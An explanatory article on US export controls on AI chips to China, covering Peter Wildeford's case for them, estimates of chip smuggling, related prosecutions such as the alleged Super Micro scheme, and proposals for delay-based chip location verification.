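# Peter Wildeford on AI chip smuggling, export control enforcement and the Chip Security Act

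## What is Peter Wildeford's case for AI chip export controls?

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and policy researcher, argues that the United States should keep its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. He co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works on AI's risks and American competitiveness in AI. On his Effective Altruism Forum profile, he describes himself as a former data scientist who now works in Washington to help government keep up with AI, and as a professional forecaster of geopolitics and elections. Since early 2025 he has run a newsletter, *The Power Law*. Reletter's directory also lists two IAPS colleagues, Oscar Delaney and Erich Grunewald, as authors of the newsletter, so an argument that appears there is not necessarily Wildeford's.

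An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or B200, is a processor built for training and running large AI models. Training a model means adjusting billions of numerical settings through a huge amount of simple arithmetic, and an AI chip does thousands of these calculations at once. Developers link many thousands of chips to train one large model. They also need chips to serve the finished model to users and to run the experiments that lead to the next one. People in the field call this computing power "compute". A country short of compute can still produce clever algorithms, but it will run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers.

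### How the rules on sales to China have moved

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods to listed countries or buyers. It introduced broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. US officials said they wanted to cut off the chips used in China's military modernisation and surveillance systems (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025).

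The first version of the controls restricted a chip only if it was fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange, kept the arithmetic speed the same, and sold the resulting chips to China as the A800 and H800. BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the data-exchange test and setting limits on processing power and on processing power per unit of chip area. Chinese companies had stocked up in the meantime. Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), described this sequence in testimony to Congress.

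Nvidia's next design for China was the H20, which has modest processing power but fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, told ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that when regulators set a limit, a new chip usually appears just below it. The Trump administration banned the H20 in April 2025, then reversed the ban that summer in exchange for 15% of the revenue. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) called the reversal, which also covered a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, "a stunning concession".

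In December 2025, President Trump went further and announced that he would allow sales of the H200. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20 and nine times the maximum the control thresholds permit. BIS wrote the decision into its rules on 13 January 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Policy has since moved partly the other way. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*, reported a November rule that lets the commerce secretary decide which buyers need more safeguards.

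These reversals reflect two ideas of what a control is for, which Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls "freeze-in-place" and "sliding scale". The Biden administration froze the permitted level of performance. Because Nvidia improves its chips every year, a frozen limit means a growing gap between what China may buy and what everyone else may buy. On a sliding scale, the limit rises as Chinese chips improve, so that Nvidia can always sell China something slightly better than the local product and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, always faces competition at home.

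### Wildeford's argument

Wildeford (2025) opposed loosening the controls in "Z.ai and Huawei aren't defeating US export controls", published in *The Power Law* on 6 August 2025, a few weeks after Nvidia had regained permission to sell the H20. The post's subtitle is "Loosening restrictions now would surrender America's technological advantage". Wildeford claims that Huawei and Z.ai, a Beijing AI developer formerly called Zhipu, had not beaten the controls, although they were the two Chinese companies most often cited as proof that the controls had failed. Wildeford also claims that the United States has a lead which the restrictions help to protect.

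Wildeford explained his underlying reasoning in a Bluesky post on 1 September 2025. He wrote that calling compute "the new oil" is a cliché but true, and he listed four properties. Compute is scarce, because demand far exceeds supply. It is concentrated, with 75% in the United States, 15% in China and 5% in the European Union. It is controllable, since "export controls actually work". And it is strategically vital, as the biggest bottleneck in AI. Withholding chips slows a buyer's AI development only if that development is limited by compute, and the effect lasts only if the buyer cannot get chips elsewhere. The case therefore depends mostly on controllability, which is also the property that critics dispute.

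The list condenses an essay by Grunewald that The Power Law published the same day and IAPS also published as *Compute is a Strategic Resource*. Grunewald makes the detailed case, and he is more guarded than the post that advertised it, writing that controls limit access "meaningfully, albeit not perfectly". To argue that compute is a bottleneck, he cited a report that OpenAI pays nearly ten times as much for compute as for salaries, and noted that models trained with more compute have kept scoring better on tests for a decade. To argue that the supply chain is concentrated, he noted that Nvidia has an estimated 80–95% of the AI chip market, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. He compared this with the 1941 oil embargo on Japan, noting that oil production was less concentrated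 then than advanced chipmaking is now.

That comparison supports the claim that a government can withhold chips, but it is less useful for judging how long withholding them works. China can try to build chip factories, whereas Japan could not create oil fields. The case against export controls starts from this difference.

### Do controls slow Chinese AI or spur it?

In August 2025, another critic, Aaron Ginn, argued in the Wall Street Journal op-ed *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy* that restricting chip exports plainly "isn't working". His example was GLM-4.5, an open model that Z.ai had just launched at 13% of the price charged by DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap, capable models had startled the industry that January. Ginn wrote that GLM-4.5 matched or beat Western standards in coding and reasoning while running on only eight H20 chips, about half the hardware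 that DeepSeek needed.

Wildeford's post looks like a reply to Ginn's piece. The two take opposite sides over the same company, and they seem to have appeared on the same day. *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), a letter to the Journal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), dates Ginn's piece to 6 August, the day of Wildeford's post. But claims that the controls had failed were common in Washington at the time, and Wildeford may have been responding to those more generally.

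Ginn's example fits Wildeford's title better than it fits Ginn's own conclusion. The H20 is an American chip that Washington had chosen to allow, so a Chinese model that runs on it still depends on American hardware. Running one copy of the model takes eight chips, but we can't infer from that how many it took to train it. The CNAS letter responded differently, arguing that the policy was only ever meant as a "speed bump" and that DeepSeek's own founder had named the chip controls as his company's biggest constraint.

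John Villasenor makes a more careful version of the criticism in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). He argues that scarcity pushes Chinese engineers to get more out of each chip, and that once China makes its own advanced chips, it will have both the efficient methods and the hardware.

Grunewald disputed the first part. If having less compute were an advantage, he wrote, countries would put tariffs on imported AI chips, companies would sell off their stock, and the new algorithms would come from universities, which have few chips, but the reverse is happening. He added that efficiency does not reduce demand for chips, because developers spend the savings on larger models and more users. His argument is convincing but limited. DeepSeek is also a weaker example than it first appeared. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of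 the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) argues that DeepSeek's success partly reflects flaws in the early controls.

The reply doesn't address the second part of Villasenor's argument, that a ban gives China its best reason to build a chip industry. One can agree that more compute is always better and still believe this. Brookings' *Ball game's over* cites the precedent of Huawei, which lost access to American chips and by September 2023 was selling a phone with an advanced processor made in China. Sun (2026) argues more generally in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that the shortage of resources is what drives the Chinese system to acquire AI capability, so a tighter shortage drives it harder.

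Defenders of controls answer that China was going to replace foreign chips anyway. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* sets out the arguments on both sides and notes that Chinese policy already seeks self-reliance and pushes out foreign suppliers as domestic ones improve. On that view, American sales would fill the gap only until Huawei catches up. Later events have supported this. By May 2026, according to Jordamøn (2026) in *Two Can Play at That Game*, a commentator's newsletter, Beijing was itself blocking the chips that Washington had spent years deciding whether to sell. Jordamøn blames the American restrictions for China's decision not to buy. Even if that is right, the sliding scale cannot keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia if their government won't let them buy its chips. In November 2026 Emily Harding of CSIS said that some policymakers felt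 misled by the argument that sales would hold back China's own industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026).

### What happened in 2026

Z.ai has since provided the best evidence against Wildeford's 2025 title. The company says it trained its GLM-5 family on roughly 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, with no Nvidia hardware at any stage. Tom's Hardware reported that GLM-5.2 led the rankings of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, GLM-5.2 scored 81.0, against 85.0 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 84.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 74.0 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August 2026 the company said it had also served a newer model, GLM-5.3-Flash, entirely from more than 100,000 Chinese chips, according to All About Industries' *Zhipu is running a new AI model*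 (2026).

The scores may be unreliable. In November 2025 Wildeford noted that Chinese models are hard to benchmark because companies may overclaim and independent testers may set the models up badly. Still, the example of Chinese success a year earlier ran on Nvidia chips, and this one does not. If the controls were meant to stop China from training a model close to the American frontier, they have failed.

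The export controls look much better as a limit on quantity. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's later Ascend 910C has roughly 60% of an H100's performance when running models. The 910C joins two 910B processors in one package, so each 910B is worth roughly 30% of an H100. Z.ai's 100,000 chips therefore come to something like 30,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses a mix of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. The gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips is not closing. In Senate testimony from June 2026, published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith said that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. He said Huawei's newest chip still trailed the H100, which dates from 2022. The research group Epoch AI reports that Huawei is still limited to an older class of manufacturing process and that its planned workaround,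 stacking circuits vertically, will not reach an Ascend chip until 2030.

Huawei also makes far fewer chips. The Commerce Department's estimate for 2025 was no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips, a figure that CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, attributes to Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler. The Washington Examiner (2025) compared it with other estimates of up to a million, and with roughly 10 million AI-capable chips from Nvidia. Huawei's output is therefore 2–10% of Nvidia's by count, or 0.4–2% by computing power after dividing by five because Huawei's chips are weaker. This calculation is crude, since not every Nvidia chip in the total is a top model, but Feith's own figure is similar, at 1–2%. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) found that the supply of high-bandwidth memory was limiting Huawei's production, and that DeepSeek's use of Huawei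 chips had delayed its next model.

So the controls have delayed China, and people now disagree about how much that delay matters. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead, which is close to CNAS's defense of them as a "speed bump". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that the value of delay depends on how soon AI becomes transformative. A lead of a few years could matter enormously if a decisive advance is near. But if it is far off, companies will compete on price and usefulness, and American suppliers will have given up the high end of the world's largest chip market for little in return.

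Wildeford's own forecasts leave open which of these scenarios is correct. In October 2025 he wrote that human-level general AI would not arrive in 2027. In November he gave a 90% range of 4 to 20 years for AI to automate science. If it takes 4 years, Huawei's vertical stacking would barely have reached the market, and a policy of delay looks very good. If it takes 20, China would have that long to build its own supply chain, and the case for controls would have to rest on something else, such as keeping chips from the Chinese military.

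The production figures also complicate the claim that controls "actually work". Both Wildeford and Grunewald put China's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 15%. An industry with 1–2% of Nvidia's output could not have supplied that alone. Much of it must have come from American-designed chips that Chinese companies bought before the rules tightened, that the US government allowed to be sold, such as the H20, or that smugglers brought in.

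## How many AI chips are smuggled into China, and how?

Wildeford does not appear to have published his own estimate of how many of China's AI chips were smuggled. The main estimates come from Grunewald, his colleague at IAPS, and from Epoch AI, which built partly on Grunewald's work. These estimates run to hundreds of thousands of chips and are extrapolated from criminal cases and news reports. An earlier IAPS report, *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, described smuggling as limited but warned that it could grow.

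### The route through Southeast Asia

In the largest cases, smugglers move whole servers, which typically hold eight AI chips each. The high price of chips in China attracts them. Liu reported in *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* that an appliance company in eastern China had ordered 300 servers with eight H100s each for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. In two bulk cases listed in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the manufacturer's price works out to about $25,000 a chip. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimates the likely profits from three reported cases at about $140 million.

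The biggest US prosecution so far concerns Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On 19 March 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment against three people connected to the company, though the indictment does not name it, according to FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported that prosecutors accuse them of conspiring from about October 2023 to divert some $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China.

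The alleged scheme began with an order from a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1. Because Company-1 was outside China, the sale looked like ordinary foreign business. But in a passage of the indictment that Epoch AI quotes, prosecutors say Company-1 placed the orders at the defendants' direction and could neither store nor use the quantities it was buying. Brokers then moved most of the servers to customers in China.

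That left Company-1 without the servers it was supposed to own. Prosecutors say the group hid this by doctoring its paperwork and putting dummy machines where the missing servers should have been, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The group allegedly used a hair dryer to fix serial-number labels to the dummies. In December 2025, a Commerce Department officer inspected what were supposed to be the stored servers. Prosecutors allege that the real ones had already gone to China, and that Sun had helped stage the dummies and lied to the officer. An inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels can't detect such a swap, which is one reason Grunewald and Fist want chips to have location verification.

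Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved from November to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

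One participant has admitted to a conspiracy, but the full $2.5 billion is still an allegation. The indictment gives a specific value for only part of what reached China, $510 million of servers in April and May 2025, according to Epoch AI.

### Smuggling that starts inside the United States

The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a second case, Operation Gatekeeper, in which buyers allegedly got Nvidia chips by claiming they were for American customers or for countries where no licence was needed. Workers at several US warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with ones for an invented company, "SANDKYAN", and prepared the goods for export as generic computer parts.

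These details come from the complaint against Fanyue Gong, who owns a New York technology company. Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, the head of a Chinese company's Virginia subsidiary. They say he agreed to tell inspectors hired for a Hong Kong logistics company not to mention that the goods were going to China. Both men have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China.

In the proven part of the case, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, partly funded by more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. The Justice Department announced the case the same day President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China.

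The $160 million figure for Hao Global includes chips it only tried to export, so adding it to totals from other cases would overstate how many chips reached China. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips from Hao Global as having reached China, a number it takes from the plea deal. At $25,000 a chip, $160 million would buy about 6,400. On that rough calculation, a little over a quarter of the chips got through.

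Other cases follow similar patterns. Prosecutors say that Janford, a supposed realtor, never did any property business. Fortune (2025) reported that it was allegedly the front for a ring that shipped 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China before law enforcement stopped two more shipments. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reported that prosecutors accuse him of sending more than $300 million of servers through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, with false documents naming permitted users and destinations. The charges came about two years after the alleged shipments, so any count of publicly known cases will miss some recent smuggling that investigators have already found or soon will.

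### How Grunewald and Fist reached 140,000 chips

Grunewald and Fist tried to estimate how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. They had reports of large-scale smuggling from six news outlets, and Singapore had arrested three people over servers worth $390 million. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, they claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per listing for separate cards. That implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although Grunewald and Fist warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers have reasons to exaggerate, and two brokers may advertise the same chips.

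Their model covers two kinds of smuggler. Some use shell companies to buy small lots of chips from resellers in other countries and send them on to China. Others set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large volumes directly from server builders or chipmakers, and divert some of the chips. Nobody knows how many of these fronts exist or how much each one buys, so Grunewald and Fist gave each unknown a range of plausible values. They then used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value from every range and calculates the total, to produce a spread of possible totals.

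The median estimate was about 140,000 smuggled chips. The summary gives a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and Epoch AI lists the 90% interval as 17,000 to 772,000. With an interval that wide, smuggling could be either a nuisance or a major source of supply.

### How Epoch AI reached 660,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI made two estimates of smuggling through the end of 2025, one based on chips leaving legitimate channels (diversion) and the other on chips on sale in China (resale). Since smugglers have to do both, the two totals should roughly match.

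Epoch AI estimated diversion by adding up the alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The total is about 282,000 H100-equivalents, of which 141,000 come from Super Micro and 111,000 from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider that Bloomberg investigated. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of 50,000 chips is suspicious, but it doesn't show that the missing chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

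Epoch AI then discounted the allegations for error and scaled up the result to account for undetected smuggling. A simplified version of the calculation takes three-quarters of the Super Micro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the rest, then subtracts a fifth for inaccurate reporting. That leaves about 150,000. If a quarter of all smuggling is detected, the true total is about 600,000, close to the 530,000 from Epoch AI's full simulation.

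The assumption that a quarter of smuggling is discovered is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling. The same evidence implies 1.5 million smuggled H100-equivalents if only 10% of smuggling is discovered, and fewer than 200,000 if 80% is.

Epoch AI estimated resale by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, it used ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips. Epoch AI increased the result to cover buyers who arrange their own imports. It also allowed for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the US had banned the H20 and the Financial Times reported that a single reseller had sold almost $400 million of chips. The median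 estimate from this method was 700,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI combined the two estimates into its published figure of 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It notes that its way of averaging raises the median and narrows the interval. As a result, the lower bound is higher than the one from either diversion (180,000) or resale (230,000). Narrowing the interval makes sense if the two methods' errors are unrelated, but both use some of the same cases, and the servers on sale in China in mid-2025 may have included many from the alleged Super Micro scheme.

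### Why the estimates are closer than they look

Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 is almost five times Grunewald and Fist's 140,000, but Grunewald and Fist counted chips smuggled in 2024, while Epoch AI measured computing power smuggled through 2025.

The unit makes a large difference because Nvidia's chips have improved quickly. Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by how many 8-bit calculations they can do per second. Janford's 400 A100s come to only 126 H100-equivalents, while Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips, mostly newer B200s, come to 111,000. A B200 counts about eight times as much as an A100, so a smuggler who switched from A100s to B200s could ship far fewer chips and still deliver more computing power.

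The table shows the medians, with 90% intervals in brackets, from Epoch AI's comparison.

| | CNAS | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Chips, through 2025 | – | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |
| H100-equivalents, through 2025 | – | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

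Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024 is only about 25% higher than Grunewald and Fist's. Measured in H100-equivalents, it is more than 50% higher, because Epoch AI assumed that smugglers carried more H100s and H200s and fewer A100s.

The agreement on chips is weaker confirmation than it seems because the estimates are not independent. Epoch AI took its ranges for the number and size of Chinese sellers in 2024 from Grunewald and Fist, and it thanks both of them for feedback. Both teams also relied on the same news reports, including the $120 million order that Liu described. A third estimate, by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents, but it also started from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024. If Grunewald and Fist misjudged the Chinese market, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

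The estimates could be too high because courts may reject some allegations, diverted chips may have ended up outside China, and Chinese sellers may have lied to reporters about their stock. The Megaspeed case matters most, since it accounts for about 40% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of cases. The estimates could also be too low, because both teams work from smuggling that someone noticed. A Chinese company that imports chips for itself, without advertising for buyers, is much less likely to appear in the news or in an indictment. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000. The Lui case, which became public five months after Epoch AI's estimate, is an example of what such a list can miss.

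### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia denied for much of 2025 that chip smuggling was a problem. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reports that in May its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" of its AI chips being smuggled to China. If the Super Micro indictment is accurate, $510 million of servers with Nvidia chips reached China in April and May of that year.

The same month, the AI company Anthropic warned of smuggling operations involving hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. PC Gamer reported that an Nvidia spokesperson dismissed this as "tall tales" and mocked the idea of hiding heavy electronics in fake baby bumps or among live lobsters. Large smugglers don't need to hide chips this way, because the servers in the biggest cases allegedly travelled as ordinary freight with false paperwork. When the Financial Times later found that about $1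 billion of Nvidia's chips had reached China in three months, Nvidia again said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

The newspaper also found no evidence that Nvidia was involved in the sales or knew about them. Nvidia's position would be easier to defend if it had claimed only that it wasn't involved and didn't know. According to Patel, the company says it can't see what happens to hardware after it leaves authorised channels. If so, its failure to find diversion is weak evidence of how much there is. By December 2025 Nvidia's tone had changed. After the Gatekeeper announcement, a spokesperson said it would work with the government and customers to prevent "second-hand smuggling" (Newsio, 2025).

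### Does smuggling defeat the controls?

Grunewald thinks smuggling is serious but the controls still work. He and Fist wrote that it probably happens on a scale that "significantly undermines" the restrictions. Three months later, in his essay on compute, he still treated the controls as a real but imperfect limit. These positions are compatible because he and Fist estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%.

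Epoch AI's estimate is harder to reconcile with that view. In its median estimate, smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power, or roughly half as much as the chips China bought legally or made itself. The interval runs from about a fifth of the total to more than half.

Even so, 660,000 H100-equivalents is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power. Combined with the one-third share, this implies China has about 9% of the world total, including smuggled chips, which is less than the 15% that Wildeford and Grunewald gave. Black-market prices also suggest that the controls have some effect, since Chinese buyers would not pay up to twice the normal price for chips they could easily get elsewhere. But in September 2024 the Financial Times reported, in an article that Grunewald and Fist cite, that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States,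 which we wouldn't expect in a severe shortage.

Wildeford's claim that export controls "actually work" is therefore reasonable at Epoch AI's median estimate, if it means that China has much less computing power than it would buy in an open market. At the top of Epoch AI's range, smugglers supplied more than China's legal imports and its own factories combined, which would make the claim very hard to defend.

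## Can a chipmaker check where its chips are?

The officer who inspected the alleged Super Micro stockpile in December 2025 could check only boxes and labels. Researchers at IAPS have argued for a check that relies on the chip itself. A trusted computer sends the chip a message over the internet and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. People in the field call this delay-based or ping-based location verification.

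### How a timed reply limits distance

The trusted computer, called a landmark server, sits at a known place, such as a data centre in Singapore. The check has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key held in its hardware. Only the holder of the key can produce the signature, but the landmark can check it.
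3. The chip returns the signed challenge, and the landmark stops the clock.
4. The landmark checks the signature, to confirm that this particular chip replied, and converts the time into a maximum distance.

The conversion is simple:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

In ordinary optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If a chip replies to the Singapore landmark in 8 milliseconds, it can be at most 200 × 8 ÷ 2 = 800 km away, dividing by two because the signal travels both ways. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal in such fibre needs 13 milliseconds each way, and a chip there could not reply in under 26. The 8-millisecond reply therefore rules out China, though the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur, 300 km away, rather than in Singapore.

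A smuggler can delay a chip's reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't speed it up. To seem closer than it is, a chip in Shenzhen would have to sign the challenge before receiving it. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds could come from anywhere within 4,000 km of the landmark, including both Singapore and Shenzhen. The method can therefore prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is in China.

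All of this depends on the key staying secret, because anyone who copied it could answer from another machine in a permitted country. James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, said that Nvidia's key is on the chip and is very small and hard to remove, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). But Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip could potentially extract its key. They propose recognising each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. In small-scale tests, their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but a working system would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips.

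### Why not use GPS?

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne, compares three ways to locate a chip.

| Method | How it works | Typical accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | The chip calculates its position from satellite signals and reports it | 3–100 m | Easy to fake, and the signals may not reach chips inside data centres |
| Network-based | The chip reports its internet address or nearby wifi and phone masts | 50–500 m | Relies on insecure public systems |
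| Timed replies | Landmarks measure how long the chip takes to answer | 10–1,000 km | Imprecise, and needs a network of landmarks |

The most precise methods are the easiest to cheat. Researchers have faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment, and a University of Texas team steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong. GPS might still be good enough to check the chips of a large American company that has little to gain from cheating and a reputation to lose. But IAPS classes shell companies as "covertly adversarial", meaning they will spend heavily to defeat a check as long as nobody catches them.

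Timed replies are much less precise, but export enforcers mostly need to know which country a chip is in. This is hard to determine near some borders. For example, Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. It is much easier in Singapore and Malaysia, which are far from China and appear in many of the known smuggling cases.

### How often would honest owners fail?

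Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travels through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of 7,500. Likewise, a chip in Singapore could take 30 milliseconds to answer a landmark in the same city if its traffic went through another country, which would be too slow to prove that the chip isn't in Shenzhen.

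The problem is worse under the strictest test, which assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. No smuggler can send a signal faster than that, but a chip that replies in 8 milliseconds could then be up to 1,200 km away instead of 800 km. After trying this test on real network data, Brass and Aarne thought honest chips might fail it more than half the time. Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist, objects that law-abiding companies would spend time and money reporting false positives while sophisticated smugglers carried on. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025), he instead recommends better vetting of customers and resellers.

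An unsigned design note, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, builds on the IAPS paper and describes how to reduce these errors. The landmarks first ping one another to measure how delay relates to distance on real networks. For each delay, the system sets a maximum distance that covers about 95% of these measurements. Each landmark then pings the chip around 20 times and keeps the fastest reply, since congestion can only add time. Combining results from several landmarks narrows the chip's possible location, and the system flags a chip only if the readings look suspicious for hours or days. Studies cited in the note located computers to within about 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States.

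Repeating the test removes the effect of temporary congestion, but it doesn't help a data centre whose traffic always takes a detour, because all 20 replies will be late. That site would need a closer landmark or a baseline measured when its chips first arrived.

Calibration also weakens the guarantee, because the limit now depends on how fast internet traffic usually travels. A well-funded smuggler with an unusually direct private line could beat it. For Singapore, the physical limit remains a backstop, since a signal traveling at the speed of light in a vacuum would still need more than 17 milliseconds to reach Shenzhen and return.

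### What about chips that never answer?

The easiest way to defeat the check is to disconnect the chip. A chip that doesn't respond might be in China, in a warehouse or broken, so a missing response is useful evidence only if owners have to explain it. Under the design note's proposal, owners would have to report when they resell or retire a chip. For data centres that are deliberately cut off from the internet, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, suggests periodic on-site audits.

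In a later IAPS report, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) acknowledges that timed replies reveal little while chips are in transit or storage. Avellar suggests using the replies as a first check, then sending inspectors or requesting a video walkthrough when something looks wrong.

The Super Micro case shows why both are useful. The missing servers were supposedly in storage, so their lack of response would not have looked strange. But an inspector could have asked staff to plug in a few machines and tested whether they responded correctly to a challenge. The dummies would have failed because they had no chips with valid keys.

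Honest owners of chips already sold could install new software, but smugglers won't, so location checks can't do much about the several hundred thousand chips that probably reached China by the end of 2025. The checks are mainly useful for stopping repeat orders. In a scheme as long as the alleged Super Micro one, a buyer that couldn't account for its first few hundred servers would have found it much harder to order more.

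A chip can also serve a Chinese company without going to China. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that a server in Singapore might belong to an American cloud provider or to a Chinese shell company training a model. Timed replies cannot reveal which, so identifying the chips' users requires other checks.

### Would the check make chips less secure?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that a location system would make the chips less secure. American agencies and companies use the same chips that Nvidia exports, so an attacker who found a flaw in the system might learn where sensitive computers are, or disable them. The center compares the system to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for law enforcement. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in it in 1994.

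The comparison is partly misleading, because the Clipper chip was meant to let the government read private messages, while a landmark records only which chip answered and how quickly. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that the check doesn't reveal a chip's exact location or what the customer does with it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that, under the bill, companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

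There is still some security risk. Data centres normally block unexpected messages from outside, so owners would have to let the landmarks' messages through, and any software that communicates with the outside world can have bugs. The fear of kill switches also has some basis. Timed replies don't require one, but both the IAPS paper and the design note discuss slowing or disabling chips that fail verification. A false alarm would then cause an outage rather than just an awkward phone call, so a buyer could reasonably accept the timing check but refuse the kill switch.

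The center also warns of extra components and slower chips. This objection is stronger against new hardware than against the software version, which uses keys already in the chips and exchanges only short messages.

### Timed replies against inspections

The most recent independent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise explained the findings in an October interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The CSET team judged methods of locating chips by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. GPS, video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software fell short on security.

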